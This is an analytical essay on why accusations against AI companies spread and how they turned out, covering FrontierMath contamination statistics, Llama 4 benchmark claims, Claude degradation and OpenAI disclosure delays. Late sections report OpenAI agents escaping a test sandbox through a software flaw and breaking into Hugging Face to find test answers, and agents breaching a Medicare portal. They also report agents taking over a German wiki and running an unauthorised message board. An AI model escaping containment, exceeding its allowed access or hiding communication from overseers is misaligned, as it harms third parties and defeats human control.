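Using a benchmark to steer development can inflate a score even if the model never sees a problem in training, so a promise not to train on the benchmark does not rule this out. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of a model, each able to solve 20% of problems of this kind on average, and tests them all on the same 180 problems. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If that variation were independent across versions, the best of the twenty would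 typically score 25% or 26%, and a developer that announced only that score would be overstating the model's ability. Real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so the boost would be smaller. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3.

Repeated testing also has a legitimate-looking benefit that no statistical correction would remove. A company that can run a very hard test whenever it likes can try out training methods and keep those that work, which makes its models better at mathematics in general. Competitors that have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model can't do this with FrontierMath.

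Glazer and Romer disagreed about OpenAI's motives. Glazer thought the score was legitimate and that the company had "no incentive to lie" about internal tests. Romer replied that this was an academic's view of reputation, and that in a market where one firm may take nearly everything, a lie only has to last long enough to win the lead. He is right that exposure doesn't always harm a company much. But a company that contaminates a benchmark can no longer use it to measure its own progress. OpenAI's researchers needed to know whether their models were improving, and good tests at this level of difficulty were scarce.

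o3's score is better evidence than either argument. OpenAI had most of the solutions, but o3 solved only 25% of the problems. A model that had memorised the solutions would have done far better. The score doesn't rule out contamination, because OpenAI could have let only some of the answers into the training data, by accident or to keep the score believable. But nobody has produced direct evidence of this, and the simplest version of the accusation, that o3 memorised the test, is very probably false.

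### Why Epoch measured 10% instead of 25%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10% on 18 April. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's o4-mini, released at about the same time, scored between 15% and 19%.

The drop from 25% to 10% looked like proof to anyone who already suspected OpenAI. Epoch AI had not taken part in OpenAI's test and could only suggest reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have given o3 more computing power or a stronger scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and manage its work. OpenAI had also used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

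The change of problems can't explain much by itself. OpenAI's score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If Epoch kept all 45 in the larger set, o3 would have scored about 15% there even if it had failed all 110 new problems. If ten of the 45 were among the problems Epoch has since made public, and so left out of its tests, that figure falls to 12%.

A different model and less computing are more convincing explanations for the released o3's lower score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an unrelated test of reasoning, had examined o3 before its release. It said that the public o3 was "a different model", and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI had said in a livestream that the company had adjusted o3 for speed and everyday use, and that its benchmark results might differ. The released model also did significantly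 worse than the December version on ARC Prize's test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. One would expect a model that uses less computing to do worse on both benchmarks.

The same thing had already happened with a smaller model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run code, and Epoch got 11%. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, passed on Glazer's explanation that OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason than its customers could get, and that the model was often good at using that time to find its own mistakes.

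Epoch's 10% result, which many people took as damning, is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. A memorised answer takes very little computing to repeat, and Epoch's larger set probably included most of the problems OpenAI had used, so a model that owed its score to memory should have kept most of it in Epoch's test. This argument isn't conclusive about the December version, because the released o3 was a different model.

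The 25% score was probably accurate, but OpenAI's comparison with other models was misleading. There is no good reason to think OpenAI invented the number, and careful readers had some warning. Chen had mentioned the "aggressive" settings in his announcement, and OpenAI's published results from December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10%, as BusinessGhana reported. But OpenAI compared o3, running on a great deal of computing, with other models' scores of under 2% from Epoch's ordinary tests. With an ordinary amount of computing, o3's lead was more like 10% against 2%, which was still a large advance but much less startling than the one OpenAI advertised. Customers could also never buy the model that had scored 25%.

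Even people close to the benchmark drew the wrong conclusion from the 25%. Glazer was shocked by it and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The European AI Office employee then tried o3-mini, which scored even higher on FrontierMath by OpenAI's measure, on problems from high-school competitions. It did somewhat worse than the employee had done in ninth grade, though it got at most a few tries at each problem, in the normal chat window and without OpenAI's extra computing. Still, the employee plausibly suggested that the mismatch arose because FrontierMath requires a final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by calculation, while the olympiad and many school competitions require a proof. About a quarter of the original FrontierMath problems were also only of olympiad difficulty, and OpenAI didn't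 say in its announcement how many of those o3 had solved.

### What the held-out problems can show

OpenAI decided not to release the December version of o3, and Epoch could test only the models that OpenAI made available, so Glazer's airtight test of o3 couldn't settle the original question. Epoch later published comparisons using held-out problems for several newer models.

The terms of access had become more precise by then. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see. OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Romer's objection therefore applies to Tiers 1 to 3 but not to Tier 4, where OpenAI had no problems without solutions that it could give to hired mathematicians.

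If a model has learned answers from the shared material, it should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. An early result suggested the opposite. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were held out from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* has the next comparison, for GPT-5.2 Pro, followed later by one for GPT-5.4 Pro.

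| Model and tier | Solved, solutions shared with OpenAI | Solved, solutions held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 32 points lower on shared |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 | 30 points lower on shared |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 10 points higher on shared |

Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. Overfitting means doing well on particular test problems without having the general skill they are meant to measure. A model that had overfitted to the shared problems would be unlikely to do so much better on the hidden ones.

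The Tier 4 gap favours OpenAI, but it is surprisingly large. If both groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier. If so, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from access, because a model could gain a little on the shared problems and still do worse on them than on the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's similar result adds less evidence than it seems to, because Epoch used the same 48 problems.

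In Tiers 1 to 3 the difference goes in the direction that a suspicious reader would expect. The question is whether 10 points is more than luck. GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of all 290 problems. If its true success rate was 50% in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them is

√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)] ≈ 0.076,

or about 7.6 percentage points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here that means a gap of roughly 15 points. The observed 10 points is well short of this, and chance would produce a gap of that size or larger, in one direction or the other, about one time in six.

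The results don't show that OpenAI had no advantage, because they are compatible with anything from a true advantage of about 25 points to a disadvantage of about 4. If access to the solutions had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score by 10 points, a serious distortion, this test would probably have missed it.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 53 held-out problems, so Epoch couldn't have fixed it just by testing more of the shared ones. Even if Epoch had split the 290 problems evenly, the gap would have had to reach 11 or 12 points to be significant. A benchmark of this size can reveal that a developer gave its model all the answers, but it is too small to detect slight contamination in a single run.

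The held-out problems may also differ from the others for innocent reasons. According to Search Engine Journal, Glazer said that Epoch was choosing them at random from a batch of problems it was about to add. Random selection within that batch doesn't ensure that the new and older problems are equally difficult. Testing a model from Anthropic or Google would help check this, because neither company has had access to either set. If their models also scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems, difficulty would explain the gap. In its posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch gave this breakdown only for OpenAI's models.

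Comparing scores on shared and held-out problems can't detect some uses of the benchmark. If OpenAI used the shared problems to decide which training method worked best, and that method really did make its models better at mathematics, their scores would rise on both sets. The results are also weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 after a public scandal about the benchmark, when it had strong reason to be careful.

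### Errors in 42% of the problems

All of these scores depended on an answer key that turned out to be much less reliable than Epoch had thought. At the launch, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, though Epoch assumed 10% to be safe.

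In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrected and removed problems made up 42% of the original 350, more than first flagged.

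Keeping the problems secret probably made the errors harder to find, because very few mathematicians could look at them. Even the few public examples received little scrutiny. The first had been online for four months when the European AI Office employee looked at it and noticed a faulty formula within five minutes. The problem's author accepted that the formula was wrong, but not that it made the whole problem meaningless.

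Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrections raised every model's score and left the ranking much the same. o3's scores of 25% and 10% therefore probably both understated its ability. The errors also weaken the held-out comparison. If the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had included five more faulty problems than their proportional share, that alone could have lowered GPT-5.4 Pro's score on them by about 9 points, nearly the whole gap.

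Repeating the comparison on the corrected problems would have been worthwhile in 2025, when the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, but it would be much less informative now. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June 2026 with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, so OpenAI's exclusive access didn't stop a competitor from overtaking it.

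OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 97.6% for that model, which corresponds to missing one of the 41 unpublished problems. With a single miss, scores on the shared and held-out problems can differ by only a few points, whatever the model saw in training. Epoch has since started a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that all of them were unsolved as of August 2026, so there was no answer key for a sponsor to see.

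## Why an ambiguous event is read as misconduct

In both disputes, people decided what OpenAI had done before most of the evidence was out. Marcus wrote in *The OpenAI board was right* that the company's talk of a coincidence was a lie. He published it on 20 May 2024, the day of Johansson's statement and two days before the Washington Post reported on the casting records. His evidence was Altman's "her" post and Johansson's account, and the rest of his confidence came from what he already thought of Altman.

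Research on rumour and probability theory help explain, respectively, why people start talking about events like this and why they then disagree about what happened, even when they have seen the same evidence.

### When rumours spread

In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed what they called the basic law of rumour:

R ~ i × a

Allport and Postman modelled the amount of rumour in circulation (R) using the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence (a). They multiplied the two factors because they thought a rumour needs both. People don't spread rumours about something they don't care about, however obscure it is, or about something they can look up. The Sky affair was high in both importance and ambiguity, since it involved a film star, a very widely used product and a resemblance that nobody outside OpenAI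 could explain.

Allport and Postman's law of rumour is less exact than it looks. They adapted it from Douglas McGregor's earlier work on how people make predictions, rather than deriving it from measurements of rumours. Importance also has no agreed scale, so nobody can check whether the factors multiply.

The general idea has better support than the formula. For *A Field Experiment on Rumor Transmission and Distortion* (1955), Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick had the head of a girls' school walk into several classes, tell one pupil to fetch her coat and books, and lead her away without explanation. They had also planted a rumour about missing exam papers. Girls who saw a classmate led away passed the rumour on more than other girls did, and made up more explanations of their own.

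Later researchers thought that Allport and Postman had neglected emotion. Anthony (1973), in *Anxiety and Rumor*, sorted people into four groups of eight by their scores on an anxiety questionnaire, then gave each group a rumour through one well-connected member. The anxious groups spread it more, although all the groups rated the topics about equally important. Four groups is a tiny sample, but an experiment with students waiting to retake an oral exam had a similar result. Those who had just watched a classmate fail repeated rumours more eagerly than those who had been reviewing easy questions. They passed on reassuring rumours as often as frightening ones, so anxiety seems to make people spread rumours without making them favour the frightening ones.

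*Rumors Have Rules*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the work of the rumour researchers Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, adds low trust in official information to the conditions that feed a rumour. An AI company's statement can reduce ambiguity only for people who believe it, while those who don't have to interpret the statement as well as the event.

An ambiguous event can also prompt people to look for evidence, which they tend to find. In 1954, residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields. American Scientist's *Rumors Have Rules* recounts how people in nearby towns then checked their own cars and found pits too. They blamed vandals, sand fleas, cosmic rays and finally fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week, drivers around Seattle, 145 kilometres away, were reporting damage. The usual explanation is that the pits were ordinary wear,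 which drivers had never noticed because they normally look through a windshield rather than at it. The pits were real, as was Sky's likeness to Johansson, but finding them gave drivers no evidence of fallout.

### How the same evidence leads to different conclusions

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence. It has two inputs. The prior is how probable someone thought misconduct was before the evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

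new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company does something that a guilty company would be five times as likely to do as an innocent one. The numbers here are invented. One observer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of misconduct, which is odds of 1 to 9. The event multiplies those odds by five, giving 5 to 9, or about 36%. Another observer starts at 40%, or 2 to 3. The same event moves those odds to 10 to 3, or about 77%.

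The first observer now thinks the company is probably innocent, and the second thinks it is probably guilty. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on how strong the evidence is. But the event widened the gap between their estimates from 30 to 41 percentage points, so each may well think the other is ignoring the facts.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise their estimates to 74% and 94%, so both would think the company was probably guilty. Without that second piece, evidence of innocence would have to be five times as likely if the company were innocent as if it were guilty to return the first observer to 10%. To bring the second, more suspicious observer down to 10%, it would have to be thirty times as likely.

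Real observers also disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is easy to get wrong. People often ask whether a guilty company would have behaved like this and, if so, treat the behaviour as damning, without asking how often an innocent company would have done the same. The ratio for the withdrawal of Sky is close to one, since guilty and innocent companies alike would probably have given in to Johansson's lawyers. The ratio for Altman's "her" post is higher, because an innocent company would have been less likely to invite the comparison.

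Another mistake is to count the same suspicion twice. Marcus listed what he considered earlier evasions by Altman, including his failure to tell the US Senate about an indirect stake in OpenAI, and concluded, "It's a pattern." That can be a sound argument. If three unrelated events are each only twice as likely if someone is guilty as if they are innocent, together they multiply the odds of guilt by eight, which raises a 10% probability to 47%. But this works only if each event is judged on its own evidence. Someone who thinks the Sky affair looks bad mainly because of Altman's record can't then add it to that record as another offence.

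### OpenAI's reputation before and after the disputes

By May 2024, people had reasonable grounds to consider misconduct more likely at OpenAI than at an ordinary technology company. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid in his communications". He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors had seen far more of Altman's conduct than any outsider, but they gave no examples at the time, and they had fallen out with him.

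OpenAI responded in March 2024 by publishing a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That conclusion falls well short of finding that he had been candid. OpenAI also kept the full review private, so outsiders had to rely on the new board's account of it.

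A second controversy began in the same week as the voice dispute. Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or even to mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Altman apologised on 18 May, two days before Johansson's statement. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company would remove it. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but they made his apology less convincing.

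OpenAI's own exit agreements affected its reputation, and they also would have made it harder for the company to clear itself if it had done nothing wrong. When former employees are free to talk and none of them reports wrongdoing, their silence is some evidence that there wasn't any. That evidence is much weaker if they stand to lose a great deal of money by talking.

Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, a column published the day of Johansson's statement, described the old board's charge against Altman as "worth revisiting" in light of her experience. The columnist, Casey Newton, went beyond the evidence when he wrote that OpenAI had gone ahead "with a voice as similar to hers as it could get" and called the demonstration a "Johansson voice clone". The board's charge was a sensible reason to give Altman's denial less weight, but it couldn't show how OpenAI had cast the voice, a process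 largely finished months before the board fell out with him.

By the time of the FrontierMath dispute, critics could cite the Sky voice, fairly or not, as another reason to distrust OpenAI. FrontierMath gave them stronger grounds, because OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and access to it had been kept from the public. People who grew more suspicious of OpenAI after January 2025 were responding to a confirmed omission.

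Some later events at OpenAI could also be read either way. Forlini (2026) reported in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* that OpenAI changed the published test scores of its new Astra model several times within hours of the launch. Some of the new numbers were better for Astra or worse for Anthropic's models. OpenAI called the changes routine and pointed out that some of Astra's scores had gone down. An honest company that was still running tests would revise its scores both up and down, while a company trying to flatter its model would mostly replace the bad ones. A full count of the changes would therefore be better evidence of OpenAI's intent than the fact that it made them.

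### Whether bad news counts for more than good

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. For *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked 103 students to imagine a large nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each of 45 news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news affected their trust far more than good news did. The only good news that made a large difference was that local citizens and environmentalists would sit on a board with the legal power to close the plant.

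Slovic gave several explanations. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident, while good news is often the absence of one. People also find sources of bad news more credible. And distrust tends to last because people avoid those they distrust, and so never have the experiences that might change their minds.

Other studies found that people's reactions to news depend heavily on their existing attitudes. In *New Information and Social Trust*, George Cvetkovich, Michael Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people who already trusted the nuclear industry took news about it more favourably than people who didn't. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but most British people were against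 the technology to begin with. People with firm views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Among people in the middle, bad news still had more effect than good news.

So people may seem generally sensitive to bad news partly because those who already dislike an industry hear what they expect to hear. American opinion of AI also leans negative, and many of the people who react strongly to a scandal at an AI company probably disliked the company already. However, the studies asked about imagined or general news items in two other industries, and questionnaire answers may differ from reactions to an actual scandal.

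None of this research can establish whether the suspicious people are right. Looking at how other accusations against AI companies turned out helps answer that question.

### Meta's Llama 4 scores

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and within days it faced two accusations of cheating on benchmarks. People still confuse them.

The more serious accusation was that Meta had trained its Llama 4 models on the test problems. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* traces this to a post on a Chinese website by a supposed insider, who wrote that company leaders had suggested "mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process". Post-training is the later stage of training, when a developer refines a model's behaviour. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, replied that the claims were "simply not true", according to ITPro's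 *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

The other accusation was that Meta had advertised scores from a model the public couldn't get. Meta had entered a version adjusted for conversation into LM Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site didn't forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But Meta hadn't made clear that the score didn't apply to the version people could download. When The Verge asked about it, Meta said it tried out all kinds of versions.

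In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This supports the second accusation and goes somewhat beyond it, because he was describing several benchmarks and LM Arena was only one. Fortune (2026) also reported that Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

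LeCun didn't say that Meta had trained on test problems, so his interview doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial. Someone who remembers only that Meta denied cheating and a senior scientist later admitted it will think Al-Dahle was caught lying, which no one has shown. LeCun is also an imperfect witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was unhappy with Meta's new AI leadership and had said he'd had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama. Still, he had little to gain by inventing a scandal at a laboratory he had helped to lead, and his account fits what outsiders had already found on LM Arena.

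Critics were right that Meta's scores were misleading. The claim that Meta also trained on the test sets is still unproven, and the evidence for it is a post by an unidentified author.

### Claims that Anthropic weakened Claude

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's model Claude had got worse. Some suspected the company of deliberately weakening it to save money on computing while charging the same price. The accusation was plausible because running a large model is expensive, a company can replace it with a cheaper version without telling anyone, and a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model has changed or the question was harder.

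*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, confirmed that Claude's answers had got worse and blamed three separate faults. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected under 1% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but a change at the end of August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software that selects each next word miss the most likely one. Anthropic also admitted that its own tests had failed to detect the problems users were noticing.

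The company denied the motive, writing that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders couldn't check this, but the details fit a series of accidents better than a plan to save money. Producing stray Thai characters, for example, would not have cut costs. The faults affected some users repeatedly and others not at all, which would explain why the complaints were so hard to reconcile.

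So users were right about what they had experienced but had no good evidence for their explanation. This is probably common, since customers can easily notice that a product has changed but have little information about why.

### Researchers who recognised their own work

Two disputes from September 2026 concern a different fear, that an AI company might take ideas from its users. Both began when a company announced a discovery and researchers recognised in it something they had been working on.

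Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported the objection of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

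Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search, which would be misleading but not theft. Two groups can also find the same thing independently, especially if they search public databases with similar methods. No outsider has examined the records that would show which explanation is right.

The other dispute was about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. After OpenAI announced a solution, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accused the company of searching their user logs and stealing their work. Forlini reported that OpenAI denied this but said "we cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

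OpenAI's answer covers two ways the mathematicians' work could have reached the company. An employee could have read their logs, which would be misconduct and which OpenAI denies. A model could also have learned from their data along with everyone else's, perhaps without any bad intention. The mathematicians could have lost their lead either way. OpenAI's admission about the second possibility is more useful to them than a flat denial would have been, because it shows what an investigator should look for. The admission was also against OpenAI's interest, which is a modest reason to believe the rest of its answer, though neither dispute is settled.

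### OpenAI's late disclosures

Critics have also accused OpenAI of being slow to reveal what its AI agents had done. On this, they have mostly been right.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Also in September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed that it had known and hadn't reported it.

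Later that month, Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, accused OpenAI of stalling throughout. By then the company had told "dozens of third parties" that its models might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments and universities.

The reason for the delay is not yet clear. A company can stay silent because it is hiding something, thinks an incident is trivial, or hasn't noticed it. OpenAI had promised a wider review of its models' behaviour that summer, and such a review would produce a series of late disclosures even if everyone conducting it was honest. The review can't excuse the delay in the wiki case, because OpenAI already knew about that incident. To judge the Medicare case, outsiders would need to know when someone at OpenAI first realised what the agent had done.

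### When people doubted an admission

An admission is usually more believable than a denial because people rarely confess to things that harm them. But when OpenAI admitted to something serious in July 2026, many people thought it was showing off.

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a collection of 869 cybersecurity exercises. It had relaxed the models' usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software Artifactory, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

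*Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) described the announcement as part of a familiar effort to manipulate the public through fear. It cited John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, who recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release. Thickstun saw a pattern: "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is." A Bluesky user quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the affair "basically a marketing pitch".

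In terms of Bayes' rule, these sceptics gave the confession a lower likelihood ratio. A confession that can only hurt a company is strong evidence, because the company would hardly ever make it falsely. But a company that gains from seeming to have a frighteningly capable machine might confess to something that never happened or exaggerate something that did, so its confession is much weaker evidence. The reasoning is valid, and OpenAI does have an interest in looking capable.

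But the comparison with GPT-2 is weak, because in 2019 OpenAI was predicting what people might do with a model. In 2026 there was a victim, Hugging Face, which had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility. The National (2026) noted that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement. If the story were invented, Hugging Face would have had to take part and make a false report to the police.

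Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, described Hugging Face's 23-page account of some 17,600 actions by the attackers, most of which failed. JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, confirmed that the flaw had existed and had since been fixed. Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agent had also got into its systems, though Hugging Face later clarified that the agent had used an unsecured service run by one of Modal's customers. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report, so the two companies' accounts weren't fully independent.

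Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside review in August by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. If OpenAI had exaggerated in its first statement for publicity, METR should have found a smaller incident than the public had believed.

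Many other critics accepted that the break-in had happened but objected to how OpenAI described it. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools said that switching off safeguards is "a human decision", and that talk of an AI acting alone takes some of the pressure off the company. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI had made a PR announcement first and an apology second. He thought the real story was that OpenAI had run dangerous models in a badly sealed environment without close monitoring. Newport (2026) argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* that the models had been set up to hack and had done so, and blamed the company's "sloppiness".

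These objections are much better supported. Newport pointed to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one occurred. Reuters reported that OpenAI didn't realise its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI also thought nobody should have been very surprised, because earlier tests had shown models could find and exploit flaws in realistic systems. But Newport went too far in concluding that nothing surprising had happened, because OpenAI had told the models to attack the systems in the exercises and they attacked another company's servers instead. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a hacking operation by a language model.

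OpenAI made the doubts worse by publishing so little at first. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more information, and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a transcript. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. In late July it added a seven-point update naming Artifactory as the software its models had exploited to get online, but the fullest account of the attack itself at that point was Hugging Face's 23-page report. OpenAI published its technical report in late August, alongside METR's findings.

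Some people believe OpenAI is lying whether it denies an accusation or admits one. Both beliefs can be reasonable in particular cases. But if someone would count either answer against the company, its answer can't be what persuaded them, and they need other evidence.

### How the suspicions turned out

The table separates accusations that people often treat as one.

| Allegation | Company's reply | Outcome | What settled it |
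|---|---|---|---|
| Meta trained Llama 4 on test problems | Denied | Unproven | Nothing so far |
| Meta advertised scores from versions it hadn't released | Said it tried out many versions | Confirmed | The label on LM Arena, then LeCun's interview |
| Claude had got worse | Confirmed, after an investigation | Confirmed | Anthropic's report on three faults |
| Anthropic weakened Claude on purpose | Denied | Unproven, and the known faults suggest accident | Nothing independent |
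| Anthropic's enzyme discovery owed something to Copenhagen's unpublished work | Said it didn't train on users' conversations | Unsettled | Nothing so far |
| OpenAI took two mathematicians' work from their logs | Denied, but couldn't rule out an effect from anonymised data | Unsettled | Nothing so far |
| OpenAI was late to disclose what its agents had done | Confirmed that it knew of the wiki incident | Confirmed | Reuters' reporting, and the date Australia was told |
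| OpenAI invented or inflated the Hugging Face attack | Had itself admitted the attack | False | The victim's earlier report, then METR's review |

The three confirmed accusations concern things outsiders could observe, such as a label on a website, worse answers or the date of a notification. The unproven and unsettled ones depend on training data, private logs or intentions. This difference may reflect what outsiders can check more than what the companies did, since an accusation about private files would remain unproven for a long time even if true.

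Three confirmed cases out of eight can't tell us how often suspicions of AI companies are correct, because these cases were famous enough to attract reporters and were chosen here to illustrate different outcomes. They exclude accusations that collapsed within a day and misconduct that nobody has suspected. The total of eight is also somewhat arbitrary, since counting the two Llama 4 accusations as one, or the two about Claude, would change the proportion. Calculating a base rate would require listing every accusation made against these companies over some period and following each to its end, which nobody appears to have done.

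## How accusations outrun their corrections

Someone who heard in May 2024 that OpenAI had copied Scarlett Johansson's voice may never have heard about the casting records. People often explain such gaps by saying that lies travel faster than the truth, which combines three questions: whether false claims spread faster than true ones, whether accusations reach more people than their corrections do, and whether a correction reaches the people who saw the accusation. The last two differ because a million people could read a correction without any of them having heard the accusation.

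Some accusations are true. Critics were right that OpenAI had quietly funded FrontierMath, and their accusation corrected the impression that OpenAI and Epoch had left.

### Whether false claims spread faster than true ones

The best-known evidence comes from Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. The researchers started with stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated, searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' websites, and traced each reply back to the tweet it answered.

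True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The difference appeared in every subject but was larger for politics than for science or finance. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so popular accounts don't explain the difference, and removing automated accounts didn't change the result. False cascades also lasted longer, an average of 150 hours compared with 72 for true ones, according to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*.

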